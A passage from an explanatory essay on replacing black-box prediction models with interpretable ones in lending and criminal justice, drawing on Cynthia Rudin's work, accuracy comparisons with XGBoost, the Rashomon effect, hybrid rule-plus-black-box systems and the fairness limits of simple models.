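A defendant can apply these rules to himself, and a judge can see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know that. Short models are also less exposed to clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong at random, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing an error, compared with 3% for the three facts these rules use.

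### Why operators keep the black box

Rudin argues that black boxes remain in use partly because companies make money from them. The company behind COMPAS sells its software, but it would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. If the software makes a mistake, the defendant suffers the consequences.

Post-hoc explanations make it easier to keep using a black box, because an operator whose customers or regulators ask only for an explanation can attach one and never try to build a simpler model. In 2018 FICO, an American credit-scoring company, ran a contest asking entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues won a prize by instead submitting an additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input. She reports that interpretable models did as well on FICO's data as the black boxes. The contest shows that even experts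 can assume they need a black box without checking, but it doesn't show how many operators would switch to interpretable models if explanation tools did not exist.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Developers could get a lump sum for a model they release to the public, instead of licence fees. She admits that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

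The ban would depend on what counts as performing equally well, and the reporting duty would depend on how hard the operator tries to build a good interpretable model. An operator that prefers its black box can compare it with a weak alternative. Rudin gives the example of comparing a neural network from 2018 with interpretable models made by a decision-tree program from 1984. A regulator could set the permitted performance gap in advance and let outsiders submit competing models, since the interpretable model in FICO's contest came from entrants who had ignored the instructions.

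### How large is the accuracy gap?

The best recent figures come from *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote. The paper compares a single small decision tree with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, on 17 datasets. The table gives wrong predictions per 1,000 new cases for six of them.

| Dataset | Single small tree | XGBoost |
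|---|---|---|
| Aging (a health poll) | 197 | 200 |
| HELOC (FICO's credit data) | 295 | 288 |
| Adult (who earns over $50,000) | 140 | 130 |
| Phishing | 47 | 27 |
| Wine | 166 | 114 |
| Rl | 239 | 172 |

By their figures, XGBoost's advantage was under one percentage point on six of the 17 datasets (including one where the tree was slightly ahead), between one and two points on five, and more than two points on six. The median advantage was 1.5 points. Rudin's claim about FICO's data holds up, since a gap of seven in 1,000 is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. But she and her co-authors now accept that single trees fall short on some datasets.

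A gap in percentage points can also understate how much a black box reduces errors. On the phishing data, XGBoost leads the tree by only about two points but makes 43% fewer errors. On the credit data it makes only about 2% fewer, so a lender would find the black box hard to justify.

The performance gap depends heavily on which interpretable model is used. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class of outcome equal weight. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.942, a decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, only 0.476. The paper's own neural network, built to have readable internal features, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, though an applicant might not find it readable. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), one reason for such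 differences is that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of inputs, like the default and the gap in the loan formula.

Developers can't easily tell in advance which interpretable model will do best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, comparing them with each other but not with black boxes. Two methods usually performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, they found no stable ranking and no measurable feature of the data that predicted which method would do best. An operator that tries one interpretable model and finds it inaccurate therefore has little evidence that the others would be inaccurate too.

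### Why a simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set*, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines it, contains all the models that are almost as accurate as the best one:

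Rashomon set = every model f under consideration with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that somebody is willing to accept. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set.

Among 1,000 applicants to the invented lender, 150 have both a past default and an employment gap. Suppose 50% of them would repay, instead of 40%, and nothing in their files shows which ones. A complex model could divide them by postcode, by the age of their bank accounts or by the length of their names, and on average it would predict 75 of them correctly. A very simple model that makes the same prediction for all 150 would also get 75 right, so it is one of a vast number of equally good models.

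Rudin (2025) generalizes the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She imagines an accurate but complicated curve surrounded by all the slightly different curves that fit about as well. If there are enough of them, one is probably smoother than the original. Noise, or randomness in the outcomes, tends to enlarge this set of curves. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noise makes models do worse on new cases than on the cases they learned from, so analysts switch to simpler types of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

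This does not guarantee a simple model for every problem. The simpler type of model must be able to approximate the complex type, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct cases where the Rashomon set is extremely small. Even when a simple model exists, no one may find it, because the search can be very hard.

The theory fits Rudin's experience of predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions.

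Images and language have little of the noise that makes simple models competitive elsewhere. If a photograph contains a chair, the right label is always "chair". Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate both fields, but she thinks image models can be made more readable. One design compares parts of a picture with examples it has learned, and can show that it classified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resembled those of known sparrows. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But the network still calculates the resemblance in a way nobody can follow, so the reader learns which parts matched but not why.

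### Passing on the hard cases

An operator doesn't have to use one model for everybody. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, put a short set of rules in front of a finished black box:

1. If a case meets any of the rules for a positive result, it gets that result.
2. Otherwise, if it meets any of the rules for a negative result, it gets that one.
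3. Otherwise, the black box decides.

A search program adds and removes rules to minimise

error of the whole system + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × share of cases the rules decide

The operator sets θ₁ and θ₂ according to how much it values short rules and wide coverage. Wang then looked for the largest share of cases that rules could take over without making the system less accurate. No system needed more than five rules.

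| Prediction | Accuracy of the black box | Share the rules could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for young people exposed to violence | 90% | 78% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 90% |
| Reoffending | 74% | 65% |
| Return to hospital with diabetes | 64% | 20% |
| Whether a Yelp review is positive | 76% | 43% |

The black box was XGBoost in the first four rows and a neural network in the last. For the reviews, the rules checked for words like "delicious" and "horrible". The diabetes result fits poorly with the theory about noise, because the outcome was hard to predict, which should favour simple models, yet rules could replace the black box in only a fifth of the cases. However, Wang tried only short sets of rules, and another kind of simple model might have done better.

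An operator can let rules decide a larger share of cases if it accepts more errors. In the data on young people, accuracy barely changed until rules decided about 70% of cases, then fell quickly. Accuracy fell much more when Wang predicted which online appeals for medical expenses would fail. The neural network alone was 96% accurate, but the system was only 77% accurate when rules decided 82% of cases. Part of this loss arose because the network used a week of daily figures on each appeal, while the rules used only what was known when the appeal launched.

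A later design gives the operator more control. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) let the operator set the minimum share of cases that the rules must decide, then find the best rule list that meets it. They also tried building the rules first and then training the black box with more emphasis on the remaining cases, which raised its accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 points. The rules made more mistakes as the minimum share increased.

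Heile and colleagues use a sequence of small trees. Each tree either decides a case or passes it to the next, and a black box decides the cases that remain. Passing at most 25% of cases to the black box cut errors on the wine data from 166 per 1,000 to 121, close to XGBoost's 114. They had to pass about 40% of cases to the black box to come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets in this test.

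These averages don't show whose cases the black box decides. For the data on young people, Wang's program produced one rule, which decided 78% of cases but could only predict a negative result, so every positive prediction came from the black box. The invented lender could similarly use two rules, "approve anyone without a past default" and "approve anyone without an employment gap". It could then say that readable rules decide 85% of its applications, even though the black box would make every refusal. Adding "refuse anyone with both" would solve the problem in this example, but a real lender might find no accurate rule for refusals. It should therefore report the share of refusals that come from rules, as well as the share of all decisions.

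People with hard cases may also get less accurate decisions. Heile and colleagues found that when a single decision tree decided some cases and passed the rest to a black box, the black box's error rate could be more than ten times the tree's. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the tree passes on the cases that are hardest to predict. They designed their training method partly to reduce the gap.

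### What a readable model can still get wrong

People can misread even a short model. A reader who sees "− 0.10 G" in the loan formula may overlook the interaction and conclude that a gap subtracts only 0.10 for every applicant. The rule "refuse only applicants with both" is harder to misunderstand. Billa and colleagues measure readability by counting a formula's terms or a tree's branches, which they acknowledge is only a stand-in for whether people understand the model.

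Readers may also mistake an interpretable model for a description of how the world works. Breiman complained that researchers treated regression coefficients as proof of causes even when the formula fitted the data badly. Equally accurate models can suggest different causes. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models of demand for shared bicycles that predict about equally well but produce visibly different charts of what drives demand. A lender could pick the most innocent-looking of several equally accurate models, much as it can pick a convenient explanation for a black box. But it would have to use the model it published to decide applications.

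A more serious objection is that simple models can hurt the people they are meant to protect. If the invented lender replaced its formula with the additive surrogate, it would also refuse people with only an employment gap. Most of these people would repay, and a disproportionate number are women. In the credit-file tests by Blattner and colleagues, a complex model under a well-chosen rule also had a smaller approval gap between majority and minority applicants than the simple models.

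Rudin's ban would not force the lender to use the surrogate, which is much less accurate than the lender's formula. But a comparison of average accuracy can miss smaller harms, because a loss of one percentage point overall could mean a loss of ten points for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants. Anyone who applies her test should compare the models' errors for each group separately.

A readable model can also be unjust. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a points system to predict which prisoners would break parole, and it counted being a "recent immigrant" against them. The CORELS rules treat young men and young women differently, and they predict arrests, which depend on police decisions as well as on who commits crimes. Readers can see these choices and object to them, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but somebody with authority over the operator still has to act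 on the objection.

A simple model also doesn't help anyone if its operator keeps it secret, so Rudin's ban would have to require disclosure as well as simplicity.

### Which decisions favour replacement?

The case for replacing a black box is strongest when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts and the outcome depends partly on chance. Much lending and criminal justice is like this, and a decision tree or a short list of rules may be almost as accurate. With photographs or free text, an operator is more likely to have to choose between accuracy and readability.

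Conflict between the parties is another reason to replace the model, because a published rule makes it much harder for the lender to choose its reasons after making a decision.

An interpretable model is also more useful when someone has to combine its result with other information. A judge who knows what a score covers can allow for what it leaves out, and an appeals officer can check a rule against the evidence an applicant brings. This advantage is smaller when the result takes effect without anyone considering other information.

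The harm that errors cause can justify either kind of model. If a black box catches many more cancers than any interpretable model, a patient would probably prefer the black box. But a refused loan applicant has little reason to accept a decision whose basis nobody can show her if the black box is right about only seven more applicants in every 1,000.

Some decisions combine both kinds of data. If the invented lender received employment histories as free text, it could use a language model to extract the dates and then apply a published rule to decide. The language model would sometimes get a date wrong, but the applicant could see the date in her refusal letter and correct it.
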